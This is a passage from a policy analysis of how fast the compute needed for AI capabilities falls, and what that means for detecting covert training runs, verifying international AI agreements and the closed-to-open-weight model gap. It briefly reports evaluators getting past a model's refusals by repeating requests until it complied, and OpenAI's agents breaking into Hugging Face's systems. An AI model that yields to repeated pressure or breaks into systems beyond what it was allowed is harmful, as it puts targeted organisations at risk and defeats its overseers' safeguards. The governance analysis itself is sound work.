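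yearly fall in compute = exp(yearly gain at fixed compute / gain per unit of log compute)

= exp(0.297 / 0.168) = about 6

The result depends heavily on which model family is used for the second number. The first two generations of Llama give yearly falls of 5-fold and 4-fold, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range is from 1 (no fall) to 50.

Other estimates vary even more. Epoch AI's opinion piece *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published figures from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI development, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. It looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least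 compute between 2023 and 2025, and found that the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or 60-fold by a weighted average.

The assumed improvement in chips may be too fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 for the chips themselves. This makes little difference to the example unless progress in methods and data is very slow:

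| Yearly fall in compute | Basis | Years to 10 MW if efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year | Years if it rises 1.34-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 2-fold | Low end of the Epoch AI author's range | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 6-fold | Central figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI author's best guess | 0.8 | 0.9 |
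| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The interval could therefore range from six months to several years. Most of these estimates also measure ability with public tests, and developers can train a model to do well on those without making it equally good at real work. The compute needed for a practical skill, such as breaking into a well-defended network, may fall more slowly than the estimates suggest.

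### What the example leaves out

The starting point of 100 megawatts is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, so new capabilities tend to appear in ever larger data centres. If a capability first needs 1,000 megawatts, the power has to fall 100-fold before it reaches the limit, and the interval in the example doubles to about three years. This rapid growth therefore makes a capability easier to detect when it first appears, though it still becomes easier to hide over time.

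The owner of a small data centre could also train for longer. A run that takes three months at 100 megawatts would take about 30 months at 10 megawatts with the same chips and methods. But the owner would finish sooner, after 21 months, by waiting 18 months for the requirement to fall to 10 megawatts and then training for three months. Training for longer therefore does not shorten the interval much.

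Splitting the work between several sites could greatly shorten the warning period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total, and each would use only about 5 megawatts. Such a project would not have to wait for the compute requirement to fall. However, it would have to coordinate 20 sites without anyone revealing the project, and exchanging data over long distances would probably slow the training.

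Figures from real models suggest that 10 megawatts is already a lot of power for training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well, but DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train it, compared with Meta's 30.8 million. On 1,000 chips, which would need about 1 megawatt, the DeepSeek run would have taken less than four months. Some observers doubt the company's figure, which also leaves out earlier experiments. Even if the true number were three times as high, a 10-megawatt site could have finished the run in about five weeks.

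A later developer may also save compute through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger existing one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation supports the premise that a compute-intensive version comes first, since someone has to train the stronger model, and it helps explain why a version that needs less compute can follow so soon.

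### Research that needs only a few chips

Better training methods reduce the compute that a covert project needs, and outsiders may see nothing of the research that produces them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware used for each from the original publication. It found that about half needed less capacity than eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was developed on a single machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. A limit on the size of data centres would therefore leave much of this research unaffected.

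Barnett's figures are probably too low for the research as a whole. They cover only published experiments, not failed attempts or later work to confirm that an idea was useful. They also leave out secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The computing capacity needed for the median innovation is growing, and if the trend continues, it will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But that many chips would use only about 1 megawatt, well below what satellites can reliably find.

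A stronger objection is that small experiments are often misleading. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI developers report that many ideas that work well in small models fail in large ones. Researchers therefore have to test promising ideas on more chips, which makes their project more visible.

Some of the most important ideas also bring little benefit until a developer uses a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than 10-fold. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

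Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language model. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They attribute most of the historical improvement to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more as compute grows.

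A 100-fold improvement over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, with chips improving 1.6-fold a year, the interval in the example would be 2.6 years instead of 1.5. But the experiments used models thousands of times smaller than current ones, so the larger gains are extrapolations, and they largely leave out improvements in data. A 10-megawatt site could also train much larger models than those in the experiments. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, more than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Slower progress at small scale therefore protects much better against a project with a few dozen chips than against one just below the satellite limit.

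### From a closed model to an open one

Publishing a model's weights can make all these calculations irrelevant, because nobody who downloads the weights has to repeat the training. Even if the developer needed a large, visible data centre, later users only need to own or rent enough hardware to run the model.

Developers of closed models, which users can reach only through the company's service, can watch for misuse, ban customers or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that developers permanently lose these options once they release a model's weights. Users can also often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's test tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

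The time an open model takes to roughly match the best closed one is a reasonable measure of how long a warning about AI lasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that this lag had averaged four months since January, based on its index of general capabilities.

AISI compared models' cybersecurity skills on 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw, and on simulated networks that a model had to attack without help. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On one 32-step simulated attack that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

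| Measure | Gap between closed and open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, makes it doubtful that the gap in cybersecurity is still shrinking. But AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so comparing their figures does not show that the gap has grown again. AISI also warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

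The four-month average gap in general capabilities may be an underestimate. It corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, but the best models have gained only about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, an open model would need about seven months to gain 8 points. *How far behind are open models* also compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But some private testers run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse, which would exaggerate the difference.

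Even so, all these estimates are under a year. The open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less successful.

### Warnings from a developer's own tests

A developer can learn what a model can do before anyone outside the company has access to it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical" capability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations.

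The tests identified the dangerous capability, whereas a photograph of a large data centre shows only that someone may be training a powerful model. But the warning from the tests came 27 days before the release began, while the construction of a large data centre can be visible for a year or more.

The start of Astra's release did not make its full abilities widely available, because OpenAI kept the weights private and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. If open-weight models follow at the pace AISI measured, they would reach a similar level between January and April 2027. This estimate is only an extrapolation, since a large advance may take longer to copy than a small one.

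Developers' tests help only when a company runs the right ones and tells others the results. A government with a covert project would have no reason to do so. Outside tests can also come too late. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model, once its weights were public. By that point the developer can't recall the model, even if the test reveals a dangerous capability.

### What governments could do in the time

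The intervals for the three technologies are not strictly comparable, because they start and end at different points, but they give an idea of how much time governments would have:

| Technology | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | First test, 1945 | First test by a second state, 1949 | 4 years |
| Nuclear weapons | First test, 1945 | Possession by a non-state group | More than 80 years so far |
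| Viruses from synthetic DNA | Poliovirus, about 3 years' work | A smaller virus, 2 weeks' work | About 1 year |
| AI training in the example | 100 megawatts | 10 megawatts | 1 to 1.5 years |
| AI cyber capabilities | Closed model | Similar open-weight model | 4 to 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's warning | Start of limited release | 27 days |

A few weeks is enough time to delay a release, restrict who can use a model or warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but not to negotiate a treaty. A few months gives organisations time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally capable open model. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for this kind of preparation.

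Not everyone can repair their systems that quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones.

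Governments that want to control compute would need to prepare well before a warning arrives. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need relatively little preparation, but without substantial further research, monitoring devices on or beside the chips could still be circumvented. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor that checks what a chip is doing, in less than two years. Even that is longer than the AI example allows at the 3-fold rate, and it excludes the time needed to install the devices.

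A legal limit on training compute would also need regular updates. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with strict limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that now requires 10²⁷ operations would require only 10²⁴ in about six years, or in about four years if the fall is 6-fold a year.

Two recent models show how a fixed limit on training computation could fail. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, although it calls this figure speculative. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index, 148 compared with 150. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh as many. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have prohibited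 GPT-5 but allowed Kimi K2.5.

Governments could instead try to slow the fall by restricting research into better training methods. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this for future work and do not estimate how much time it might gain. The restrictions would be hard to enforce because half of the innovations Barnett studied needed so few chips, which also makes the research hard to detect. Restrictions might work better against ideas that have to be tested in large data centres.

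Governments may not use extra time well. The warnings about Israel's reactor and Pakistan's centrifuge purchases came years before either country had a usable weapon, but they stopped neither programme. If a government took as long to decide how to respond to an AI model, the model could already be available to download.
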